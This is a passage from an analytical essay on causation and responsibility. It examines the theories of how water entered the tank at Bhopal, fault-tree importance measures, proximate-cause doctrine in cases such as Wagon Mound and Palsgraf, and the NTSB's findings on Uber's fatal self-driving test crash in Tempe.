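On this account, about 500 litres of water leaked past the valves and flowed through the vent pipes into the tank. Nitrogen under pressure would normally have kept liquids out, but the tank had been at almost atmospheric pressure since 22 October, and attempts to restore the pressure on 30 November and 1 December failed.

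Macleod records three objections: the water had too little pressure to climb seven metres, closed valves blocked its path, and investigators who drilled into the lowest point of the connecting pipe two months later found it dry. She also gives possible answers. Nobody knows which valves were open, and the pipe could have been dry because the reaction blew it clear or because the water ran out through leaking joints.

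In March 1985, the head of Union Carbide Corporation's investigation said that 120 to 240 gallons of water (about 450 to 900 litres) could have entered the tank "inadvertently or deliberately", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. The company later maintained that it was deliberate. Kalelkar (1988), a consultant at the firm Arthur D. Little, gave the fullest version of this account in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*. He argued that a disgruntled worker who meant to spoil the batch removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose in its place.

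The evidence for sabotage is circumstantial: a missing gauge, a hose left running, altered log sheets, and a commotion during a tea break. According to Macleod, everyone on shift disputes the story. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* adds that Kalelkar, whom the company presented as independent, had been a member of its own investigating team. Broughton says that the company also blamed a previously unknown group of Sikh extremists, which weakens its credibility. But the Indian government also had interests in the dispute, since it was claiming damages from Union Carbide and had held a 22% stake in the subsidiary.

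Macleod describes two more theories. One is that water or caustic soda seeped into the unused tank over several weeks. The other is that a worker trying to restore the nitrogen pressure connected a water hose by mistake. Critics dismissed the second theory because the plant's pipes had different colours, labels and nozzle sizes. Macleod replies that an estimated 150,000 drivers a year in Britain put the wrong fuel in their cars.

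The theory that a worker connected the wrong hose by mistake deserves to be taken seriously because it accounts for much of the evidence for sabotage. It would explain the missing gauge and the running hose, and frightened workers might have altered the logs after an honest mistake as readily as after a crime. If there was a hose on the tank, whether Bhopal began as misuse or as an accident depends on what one worker thought was in the hose. Physical evidence could not have settled that, and Macleod thinks it is now too late to be sure of any of the four theories.

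### What the worker's intention changes

The trigger would count as misuse if it was sabotage, and as an accident if it was a washing error or a hose connected by mistake. In every version, the refrigeration was off and the flare was missing a pipe. Leveson therefore holds that whether it was sabotage or error makes no difference to understanding why the disaster happened. A similar leak had occurred the year before, and she thinks that if the pipe washing had not released the gas, something else would have.

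I think this is mostly right, but Union Carbide had one argument that it does not answer.

 

According to Macleod, the company argued in 1985 that nobody can design a safety system against deliberate malice. Union Carbide (2004) still maintained that its systems would have kept water from entering by accident. If its engineers had good reason to believe that, they were less careless in building a scrubber only for small leaks. Whether someone let the water in deliberately therefore affects whether anyone was at fault for the undersized defences.

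The argument does not affect whether they were factual causes, and the company's reasons for confidence were poor. Leveson reports that the company's own auditors had warned in 1982 about leaking valves and about workers cleaning filters without slip blinds. The operating manual required refrigeration whenever there was MIC in the system, so the argument does not excuse switching it off either.

### Who paid and who went to court

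*Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Indian government planned to argue that Union Carbide had taken "major design shortcuts" and left out safety features that its plant in West Virginia had. No court ruled on that claim for damages, because the company settled in 1989 and paid $470 million to the government, which acted on behalf of the victims. Broughton writes that the company accepted moral responsibility, and that the sum rested partly on a disputed count of 3,000 deaths. Families of the dead received $2,200 on average.

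The criminal case lasted until 2010, when the Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal convicted seven Indian employees, from the chairman down to an operator, of causing death by negligence. Each received two years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees, about $2,100, and all seven got bail immediately. The court also fined Union Carbide India 500,000 rupees. Prosecutors had brought a more serious homicide charge, but the Supreme Court reduced it in 1996. Frontline's *Flawed process* describes the outrage at the short sentences that followed. The American parent and its former chairman, Warren Anderson, never appeared for trial.

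The defendants blamed a mistake by a local employee and the American parent company, which had designed the plant. The magistrate, Mohan Tiwari, accepted that the design was bad, but held that managers who knew about the defects should have acted. He wrote that a criminal conviction needs a "direct and proximate cause", and found that years of omissions met this requirement.

Tiwari listed eight "major contributors to the disaster", including declining maintenance and training, a shortage of spare parts, and failed alarms, but not the entry of water. By the court's account, the Indian scientists had identified the main "causa causans", a legal term for the effective cause, as the needless storage of so much MIC in large tanks. The plant held about 90 tons, although it made only three or four tons of pesticide a day. Like INSAG after Chernobyl, the scientists and the magistrate emphasized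 underlying conditions over the event that triggered the disaster.

Tiwari followed Rasmussen's rule for assigning responsibility and traced causes back only as far as people who had control over what they did, more of whom worked in offices than at the valves. Economic causes lie further back. Broughton writes that competition had led the subsidiary to make MIC itself instead of importing it. Indian farmers then bought less pesticide, and by 1984 the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity and was up for sale. An analyst who stopped at these economic causes would call Bhopal a structural risk.

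### Weighing causes by probability

Leveson's belief that something else would have released the gas is a claim about probability. Risk analysts often study such claims with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harm and works down to the events that could produce it. An "and" gate joins events that must all happen, and an "or" gate joins events when any one of them is enough. An analyst can use the tree to list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events sufficient for the harm. The events in a cut set with several members are Mackie's INUS conditions. An analyst who has probabilities for these events can rank them, which Mackie's logic could not do.

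Take a plant with five defences, with all the figures invented. Each defence fails one time in ten, independently of the others. A trigger gets past all five with probability

(1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that managers have made a budget decision that disables all five. The probability becomes

1/50 × 1 + 49/50 × 1/100,000 = 0.0200098,

or about 1 in 50. Nearly all of the risk, about 99.95%, runs through the decision, and ruling the decision out would reduce the risk about 2,000-fold. If a trigger comes along every ten years, the plant can expect a disaster about once in 500 years, while an engineer who assumed independence would have promised one in a million years.

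Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several defences fail together because of one shared cause. Adding more barriers does little to reduce the risk if the same cause can disable them too. A sixth defence of the same kind would leave the risk at about 1 in 50, but one that the budget decision could not affect would cut it to about 1 in 500.

Analysts summarise such results with importance measures, which compare the risk as it stands with the risk if one event were impossible or certain.

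| Measure | Meaning | Budget decision | One defence's ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell–Vesely importance | Share of the risk from combinations that include the event | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| Risk reduction worth | Present risk divided by the risk if the event were impossible | About 2,000 | 1.0005 |
| Risk achievement worth | Risk if the event were certain, divided by the present risk | About 50 | 1.004 |

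These shares can add up to more than 100%. Without the budget decision, a disaster would require all five defences to fail, so each failure would have a share of 100% and the shares would total 500%. A fault tree therefore does not show how to divide blame or damages.

The measures can also disagree about which cause matters more. In the earlier example of a forest fire that needs both lightning (present on 1% of occasions) and dry leaves (90%), the two conditions each have a Fussell–Vesely importance of 100%, since removing either prevents every fire. But the risk achievement worth is 100 for the lightning and only 1.1 for the leaves. Only risk achievement worth matches the usual habit of naming the rare condition as the cause.

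A fault tree does not automatically favour distal causes either. If there is only one possible trigger, removing it removes the whole risk, which is more than managers can achieve by changing their budget. Each trigger matters less when there are many. Suppose the four theories of how water entered the tank at Bhopal were equally likely routes. Blocking one would cut the risk by a quarter, while ruling out the budget decision would still cut it about 2,000-fold. Leveson's claim rests on this arithmetic, which holds only to the extent that the plant had many ways to go wrong.

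Bhopal fits the example only in part. Saving money explains the refrigeration shutdown, the missing supervisor and, indirectly, the setting of the temperature alarm, but not the water curtain, which was too low by design. A shared cause can still account for most of the risk without disabling every defence. If the invented decision made each defence fail only half the time, about 98% of the risk would still depend on it, and ruling it out would cut the risk about 63-fold.

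### Frameworks from the study of global catastrophes

Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole have proposed several ways to look for causes beyond the first event. Bhopal was far smaller than the disasters they had in mind, but it fits their categories well enough to show which factors each one helps identify.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas complained that their field concentrated on hazards, the sources of danger, and neglected vulnerability and exposure. Vulnerability is whatever weakness allows a hazard to do damage, and exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability. At Bhopal the hazard was the MIC and whatever set it off, so the dispute over sabotage is entirely about the hazard. The vulnerabilities included the broken defences and the residents' ignorance that a wet cloth over the face might have saved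 them. Exposure came from the site, which Macleod describes as close to the old town and to bus and railway hubs, with slum housing around it.

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Shahar Avin and colleagues sort scenarios by the critical system that a catastrophe damages, the way it spreads, and the failures to prevent or limit it. For Bhopal, these would be human lungs, the wind, and the failures of the defences and the siren. There is no separate category for the trigger. The classification helps a planner who wants measures that work against many triggers, but it is less useful to a manager deciding whether to hire guards or buy slip blinds.

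Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), do include how a catastrophe starts in their account of risk. They describe three layers of defence: prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. The probability of extinction is the chance that prevention fails, times the chance that response fails given that prevention has, times the chance that resilience fails given that both have, so halving any one of these chances halves the risk.

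At Bhopal, prevention meant keeping water out of the tank. Response meant the scrubber, the flare, the water curtain and the siren, and resilience meant hospitals and neighbours who knew what to do. Whether the trigger was misuse or an accident matters a great deal for prevention but much less for response and resilience. A slip blind stops water from pipe washing but not a saboteur with a hose, while a working flare burns the gas in either case.

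Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg also warn about underlying risk factors that weaken several layers at once, which is common-cause failure on a larger scale. Their calculation allows for this because it multiplies probabilities that are each conditional on the earlier failures. An analyst goes wrong by multiplying estimates of how each layer performs in normal times.

### When nobody knows the rates

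This weighing requires probabilities, and rare disasters seldom provide enough data to estimate them. The Bhopal plant had made MIC for no more than about five years. If a plant runs for n years without a disaster, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n a year. Five years without a disaster therefore rule out only rates above about 0.6 a year, which is too weak a limit to show that a plant is safe for people living nearby.

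The budget decision in the example has the same problem. If its probability were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 50, the total risk would be about 1,000 times lower, and the decision would account for only half of it. An analyst who knew only that the probability was somewhere in that range would still know that the decision accounts for at least half of the risk, so it can be possible to rank causes even when the total is too uncertain to be useful.

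Sabotage is harder to include because a saboteur can wait for a night when the defences are down, so the analyst cannot treat the trigger and the defences as independent. A cause that nobody thinks of is also left out of the tree and adds nothing to the estimated risk. Lawyers for Union Carbide India used this kind of omission as a defence before the Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal, saying that nobody had estimated that 28 tons of MIC vapour could escape in two hours.

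## The Wagon Mound fire, 1951: how courts decide which causes count

Because Union Carbide settled, no civil court had to decide whether its design choices were a legal cause of the deaths at Bhopal. Courts regularly decide such questions in smaller cases, and unlike most accident investigators, they have to explain why they stop tracing causes where they do. A fire in Sydney Harbour led to two lawsuits that reached the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia. The company responsible for the oil that burned won the first case in 1961 and lost the second in 1966.

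### Two lawsuits over one fire

The Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961) sets out the facts of the fire. Early on 30 October 1951, the crew of the Wagon Mound carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil spill into the harbour. By mid-morning the oil lay thick near a wharf about 600 feet away, where the company Morts Dock was refitting another ship. Its works manager stopped all welding and asked the manager of the oil company's wharf whether it was safe to go on. The answer, and his own belief that furnace oil would not burn in the open, persuaded him to let the work resume. On the afternoon of 1 November, molten metal fell from the wharf onto some cotton waste floating on a piece of debris. The cotton set fire to the oil, which then set fire to the wharf.

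Morts Dock sued Overseas Tankship, which had chartered the Wagon Mound. Morts Dock's lawyers argued at trial that the spill must have been petrol, solely because it had burned. The judge found that the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council held that Overseas Tankship was therefore not liable for the fire.

The owners of two damaged ships brought their own suit, *Miller Steamship Company, Pty., Ltd. v. Overseas Tankship (U.K.), Ltd* (1963), which Justice Walsh heard in the Supreme Court of New South Wales. His findings, reprinted in H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, differed slightly from those in the earlier suit. He found that the Wagon Mound's officers would have regarded a fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. He concluded that the damage was not reasonably foreseeable and rejected the negligence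 claim.

The Privy Council reached the opposite conclusion from the same findings. Lord Reid reasoned that a sensible person may ignore a small risk if avoiding it would be costly, but that there was "no justification whatever" for discharging the oil, which was an offence and a waste of money (*Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, 1966). e-lawresources' *The Wagon Mound No.2* also quotes him as saying that a vigilant engineer would have noticed the spill early.

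Lord Reid also suggested why the evidence had differed. If Morts Dock had proved that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, Overseas Tankship could have replied that Morts Dock's own manager should have foreseen it too. A plaintiff's own carelessness was then a complete defence in New South Wales, so Morts Dock would have lost anyway. The ship owners could safely argue that the danger was foreseeable because they had not been welding.

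### Factual cause and legal cause

Courts usually take two steps, first asking whether the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the harm. The spill plainly was, as were the welding, the floating cotton and the manager's decision to resume work. This step can be hard when nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crewman who drowns after falling from a tug that has no life preserver. A court may not be able to tell whether anyone would have thrown one in time, and far enough, to save him.

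The court then asks whether the factual cause was also a legal cause, which need not be the most immediate cause. In the ship owners' suit, the legal cause was a spill two days before someone else's welding triggered the fire.

There can also be several legal causes. If the ship owners had also sued Morts Dock and proved that resuming welding was careless, a court could have held both companies liable. Courts have traditionally let the victim in such a case collect full damages from either wrongdoer. Some older rules did select a single cause. Under the "last wrongdoer" rule, if several attackers separately gave someone a mortal wound, only the last was the legal cause of death. Courts today use less mechanical tests, though each has its own problems.

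### Directness

In *Re Polemis* (1921), a ship was carrying cases of petrol or benzine, some of which had leaked. Dock workers unloading the ship carelessly knocked a board into the hold. It struck a spark that ignited the vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that some damage from a falling board was foreseeable, but a spark was not. The English Court of Appeal held the charterers, who were responsible for the workers, liable for the whole ship, worth about £196,000. In its view, foreseeability mattered only in deciding whether the workers had been negligent. If they had been, the charterers had to pay for every "direct" consequence.

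The Privy Council rejected this rule in 1961 because it could make someone pay for a catastrophe after a trivial lapse. It also found the rule's results arbitrary. Suppose A and C suffer the same unforeseeable fire damage, and A also suffers minor damage that was foreseeable. Under *Polemis*, only A could recover for the fire. Morts Dock was in A's position because the oil had also fouled its slipways.

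Nobody could say clearly what "direct" meant. The Australian judges who heard Morts Dock's case before it reached the Privy Council decided that the fire was a direct result of the spill. Justice Manning conceded that "improbability was heaped upon improbability", but thought that an ordinary man would name the spill as the cause without hesitation. The Privy Council replied that this man would probably add, "I never should have thought it possible." On this view, the ordinary habit of picking out one cause, which Hart and Honoré wanted the law to respect, does not determine who should pay.

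Merrills (1973), in *Policy and Remoteness*, thought the facts of each case made its rule look better than it was. In *Polemis*, the defendants' workers ignited the defendants' leaking cargo, so it seemed fair for the defendants to bear the loss. In the *Wagon Mound* case, the wind, the tide and the plaintiff's welding all played a part after the spill. Merrills argued that the aims of a just result and a clear rule could support either decision. Either rule would have been easy to apply in *Polemis*. In the *Wagon Mound* case, the directness rule would have forced the Privy Council to decide whether the fire was a direct result of the spill, and the foreseeability rule avoided that difficulty.

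### Foreseeability

Since 1961, courts in England and much of the Commonwealth have asked whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred, though not necessarily its extent. This test produces odd distinctions of its own. Under it, if the board in *Polemis* had fallen through an unexpectedly weak hull and sunk the ship, the owners could have recovered her full value, because damage from the impact was foreseeable. They could not have recovered it for the fire, which was not foreseeable.

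The answer also depends on how broadly a judge describes the damage, as some of the cases that Merrills discusses show.

| Case | Foreseeable harm | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963) | A child burns himself on a lamp left by an open manhole | The lamp fell into the manhole and exploded, burning a boy of eight | Liable |
| *Doughty v. Turner* (1963) | A cover slips into a vat and splashes hot liquid on someone | The cover reacted with the liquid and caused an explosion, which burned a worker | Not liable |
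| *Smith v. Leech Brain* (1961) | A splash of molten metal burns a worker | The burn triggered a fatal cancer | Liable |
| *Tremain v. Pike* (1969) | Rats on a farm bite a worker | The worker fell ill from contact with rats' urine | Not liable |

Hughes and Doughty were each burned in an unforeseeable explosion. The House of Lords treated the explosion in Hughes's case as a variant of the danger that the workmen had created, while the Court of Appeal treated the one in Doughty's as a new danger. Merrills defends the difference because leaving lamps and an open hole where children could play was obviously dangerous, but nobody would have thought much about splashes from the vat if there had been no explosion. His explanation is sensible, but it depends on how much the defendants were at fault as well as on what they could foresee. He is less sure about the rats, and thinks one could argue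 that the illness was a variant of the danger of bites.

*Smith* follows an older rule that a wrongdoer takes the victim as he finds him, even if the victim has an abnormally thin skull or, in this case, precancerous tissue in his lip. The two reasons Merrills offers for the rule are that unusually vulnerable people need the law's protection most, and that a defendant who happens to injure someone unusually tough pays less. Both reasons are about fairness and apply whether or not anyone could have foreseen the cancer.

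The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that foreseeability can be redundant. A negligent defendant, by definition, ought to have foreseen some harm. Asking about foresight again helps only if the harm that occurred differed from the one that made the conduct careless, and in that case it seems better to compare the two harms directly.

### Palsgraf and the unexpected victim

The best-known American case on this problem is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Two railway guards helping a man onto a moving train dislodged his package. It contained fireworks, though nothing about it showed this. The fireworks exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000, but New York's highest court reversed the award by four votes to three.

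Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the guards may have wronged the man with the package but had not wronged Palsgraf. He reasoned that people owe a duty of care only to those they can reasonably foresee putting at risk. Nobody could have foreseen that a small package endangered a woman standing far away, so the railway had breached no duty to her, and Cardozo did not need to consider legal cause.

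Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. If the guards were careless, he reasoned, they wronged anyone their carelessness injured, however unexpected the victim. He agreed that liability had to stop somewhere, but he treated the limit as a question of proximate cause. He wrote that the law declines to trace events beyond a certain point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice, and he called this "practical politics" rather than logic.

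Andrews said a court should consider whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, whether it led to the harm in a natural and continuous sequence, how far apart the two were in time and space, and whether a prudent person could have foreseen the harm. He would have let the jury's verdict stand, because the explosion followed at once and Palsgraf was not far away. His list of factors is realistic, but it includes no rule for weighing them when they conflict.

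### Harm within the risk

In its Restatement Third of Torts, the American Law Institute adopted a rule closer to Cardozo's reasoning, but applied it to harms as well as victims. Under section 29, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, gives the example of an adult who negligently hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on someone's toe. Handing over the gun was wrongful because the gun might go off, not because it was heavy, so the adult is not liable for the toe injury.

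This rule handles coincidences well. Suppose a train, because it is speeding, reaches a spot just as a tree falls there. The speed was a factual cause of the collision, but speed limits do not exist to keep trains away from falling trees. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* describes a driver who carelessly backs into a surgeon's car and delays her, and a patient who then dies in the care of a less experienced doctor. A court applying section 29 could say that careless reversing is wrongful because it risks hitting cars and people, and that the patient's death falls outside that risk.

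Judges applying the rule must still decide how to describe the risk, such as whether the danger of rats is that they bite or that they make people ill. The rule also fits poorly with the thin-skull rule, which holds someone who wrongfully strikes a light blow liable if an unusually fragile victim dies, even though the risk of death is seldom what makes such a blow wrongful.

Another problem is that it compares only the type of harm and ignores how the harm came about. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man sets a bomb beside a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and the guard dies. The guard's death is exactly the harm that made the bomber's conduct wrongful, but under the traditional doctrine the bomber is not a legal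 cause of it, because the stranger relit the fuse.

### Intervening acts and superseding causes

The stranger's act is an intervening act, and the traditional doctrine treats it as a superseding cause, which ends the bomber's liability for the death. An intervening act usually has this effect only if the person acted freely, understood what they were doing, had their own motive, and either meant to do harm or was reckless. Coercion, insanity or extreme youth can prevent this. Negligence is normally not enough, so if a driver injures someone and a doctor then treats the injury carelessly, the driver usually remains liable for the worse injury, and the doctor may be liable too.

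An extraordinary natural event can also be a superseding cause, but only if it comes after the defendant's conduct. A weakness the victim already had does not count, however rare it is. Foreseeability cannot explain this difference, because both may be equally unforeseeable.

Under section 34 of the Restatement Third, courts apply the same test as under section 29 when someone else's independent act or a natural force is also a factual cause of the harm. A later crime therefore does not automatically relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. If a landlord leaves a building's front door without a lock and an intruder attacks a tenant, both the landlord and the intruder can be legal causes of the tenant's injuries, because the danger of intruders is what made the missing lock negligent.

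An intervening act can end a defendant's liability even if it was foreseeable. In *McKew v. Holland* (1969), which Merrills discusses, an employer's negligence had left a man with a leg that sometimes gave way. A few days later he started down a steep staircase with no handrail and no one to help him, felt his leg give way, jumped and broke his ankle. The House of Lords held that his own unreasonable conduct had broken the chain of causation, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. He received £200 for the first injury instead of £4,915 for both. Merrills thinks this was fair, since the foreseeability rule is meant to protect defendants from liability for unpredictable harm without making them liable for everything they could have predicted.

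American courts have divided over such questions in cases about products. Abrams describes a driver who hit another car at 107 miles per hour while using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed. She had apparently told her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 and post it. Snapchat's terms prohibited illegal use of the feature, and a message warned users not to use it while driving. The injured man sued Snapchat, saying the design had encouraged her to speed. The trial court thought her criminal driving and disregard of the warning had broken the chain of causation. Georgia's Supreme Court disagreed in 2022 and sent the case back. Her crime did not necessarily protect the company from liability if the design was unreasonable and a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen some such harm.

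The Texas Supreme Court was stricter in *Union Pump v. Allbritton* (1995), although no crime was involved. A defective pump caught fire at a Texaco plant. About two hours later, after workers had put the fire out, an employee slipped while taking a shortcut over pipes still wet from the hoses. The court found the defect too remote from her fall. It relied partly on foreseeability, but acknowledged that its decisions about intervening events also involved policy.

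### Is a legal cause really a kind of cause?

The American legal realists, who argued from the 1920s that judges' policies mattered more than their stated rules, agreed with Andrews. Henry Edgerton and Leon Green held that a court first decides, for reasons of fairness and social interest, whether a defendant should pay, and then whether to call the conduct a proximate cause. The realists could point to *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), in which a railway whose sparks started a fire that spread through a neighbourhood had to pay only for the first house. This limit helped protect a young industry from ruin. According to Abrams, every other American jurisdiction has rejected it. Fire spreads the same way everywhere, so only policy could explain why New York limited liability to the first house.

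Hart and Honoré thought most of the doctrine reflects a real distinction. In their account, a free human act or an abnormal coincidence can begin a causal chain, and another such event can break it. This explains the prison bomb well, and also why courts treat an existing weakness differently from a later natural disaster. It explains remoteness less well, because causal influence often seems to fade gradually, without any single event breaking the chain.

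The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that causation is a natural relation that comes in degrees and does weaken as it passes through more events. If the law aims to punish and compensate according to what people have done, he thinks it has to follow that relation and not a judge's view of good policy. Critics reply that someone who posts poisoned sweets across a continent, or buries a bomb that explodes years later, is no less the cause of the deaths. Moore's defenders can answer that the number of events in between matters more than distance or time, but it is unclear how anyone would count them.

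The same oil, cotton and molten metal produced the same fire in both *Wagon Mound* suits, but the spill was a legal cause in only one of them. That is hard to explain if legal cause, as courts use the term, is only a physical relation. Moore could reply that foreseeability measures fault and that lawyers mislabel it as causation. This is a good criticism of the label, but in making it he would concede that courts often decide "proximate cause" on grounds other than causation. The Restatement Third draws much the same conclusion and prefers the term "scope of liability".

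Abrams defends the old term by treating proximity as a comparison. If C causes a harm through D, then D is proximate relative to C, just as New York is closer to Boston than Philadelphia is. A court should start from the injury, trace the causes backwards, and stop once it finds people who can properly bear full responsibility. An earlier wrongdoer escapes responsibility because someone nearer has "absorbed" it, not because the earlier act was too far away.

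This is a stop rule in Rasmussen's sense, and a more explicit one than most. It suits the Snapchat case, where the company's influence ran through the driver. It is less useful in the *Wagon Mound* case, because the spill did not cause the welding. The two were on separate causal paths that met at the fire, so neither was proximate relative to the other. Even along a single path, the comparison shows only who was nearer. To decide whether the nearer person should bear all of the responsibility, Abrams needs separate principles with a moral justification, which the realists would probably call policy.

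The Snapchat crash would count as misuse in the triad if one looked only at the driver, who broke the law and the company's terms. A court could still hold the company liable, because her wrongdoing and an unreasonable design can both be legal causes of the same crash.

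## Two crashes with a distracted driver: Uber in Tempe and Tesla in Key Largo

In March 2018 and April 2019, two cars in the United States killed people while software was steering and the person in the driver's seat was looking down. The first, in Tempe, Arizona, was an Uber self-driving test vehicle with an employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The second, in Key Largo, Florida, was a private Tesla with its owner in the driver's seat. Federal investigators and criminal prosecutors examined the Tempe crash, and a civil jury heard the Key Largo case. The most immediate human failing was almost the same in both crashes, so comparing them helps separate what happened on the road from what each institution was looking for.

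### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, outside a crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the Volvo with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and its own driving software. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, and her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

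The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
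| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; no longer possible to steer around it; a one-second pause before any emergency braking begins | |
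| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so although she was walking steadily across the road, it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

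Uber included the one-second pause deliberately. It told the NTSB that false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently when there was no need, and that the pause gave the operator time to take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if braking within a set limit could still prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the impact.

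The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, just after Herzberg had entered the neighbouring lane, and the street lighting was good enough for a driver to see her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

### One probable cause and five contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed five contributing factors. Three concerned Uber's self-driving unit: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate protection against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB traced all three to the unit's inadequate safety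 culture. The other two were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of tests on its roads.

The evidence against Uber was strong. Its self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera recorded every operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. On the night of the crash, she was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was, for 34% of the time the car was moving.

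Several of these failings look like factual causes. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and missed Herzberg. A second operator might have seen her or kept Vasquez off her phone. The but-for test therefore gives no reason to rank Vasquez's distraction above the other failings.

Hart and Honoré's principles explain the order better. Vasquez's use of the phone was deliberate and broke a company rule. But the NTSB also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at noticing failures as these become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her conduct was abnormal by the company's rules, although some loss of attention was normal for a person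 in her job. Streaming a television show is harder to excuse as a lapse of attention, and the NTSB described her long downward glances as deliberate.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had been complacent too. He said the company had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. He also thought the crash was too predictable to be called an accident.

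The NTSB's recommendations address causes further removed from the crash than the probable cause it named. It addressed the first two of its six recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators, and one to Uber. It wanted companies to submit safety plans, including plans for keeping operators attentive, and regulators to assess them. The statement of causes does not mention NHTSA, although Landsberg wrote that the board had "chastised" the agency for inaction.

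The two lists serve different purposes. By regulation, the NTSB does not assign fault, and a statute bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. But Congress requires it to determine a probable cause. For Tempe, the NTSB traced the causes back only as far as the nearest person, much as someone assigning responsibility would. When it chose remedies, it followed Rasmussen's rule for improving a system and looked for organisations that could make changes.

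### How far other investigators go

The same ranking appears in aviation. Michael Holloway and Chris Johnson counted the causes in selected NTSB reports on aviation accidents from 1996 to 2003. Human error was the most common cause, but many reports also cited management and regulation, more often as contributory causes than as primary ones. These counts describe what investigators wrote, so they cannot show whether human error was the most important cause.

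Johnson and Holloway also counted causes in Canadian aviation reports. Canada's Transportation Safety Board normally lists causes and contributing factors under one heading, so the American board's division of them into two ranks is a convention that investigators can work without. If the Canadian board had investigated the Tempe crash in its usual way, its report would have listed Vasquez's phone use and Uber's lack of oversight together, with no "probable cause" for headline writers to quote.

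*What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010), by Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel, the critic of Reason's model, gives some idea of why investigators stop looking for causes where they do. It draws on interviews with 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Ideally, investigators find the causes first and then choose remedies. But many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those that already had an available remedy, so the available remedies helped determine which causes the investigators found.

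Most of the pressures the investigators described came from their organisations and working conditions, and had little to do with faulty reasoning. The sample was small, and people do not always know why they stopped looking for causes. Still, the finding supports Rasmussen's guess from 20 years earlier that analysts often stop searching when they reach a cause they know how to fix.

The NTSB can ask a state to review applications for road tests, but it has no comparable remedy for companies racing to build a self-driving car. This may be why its causes for the Tempe crash don't include that competition.

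### Whether competition switched off the brake

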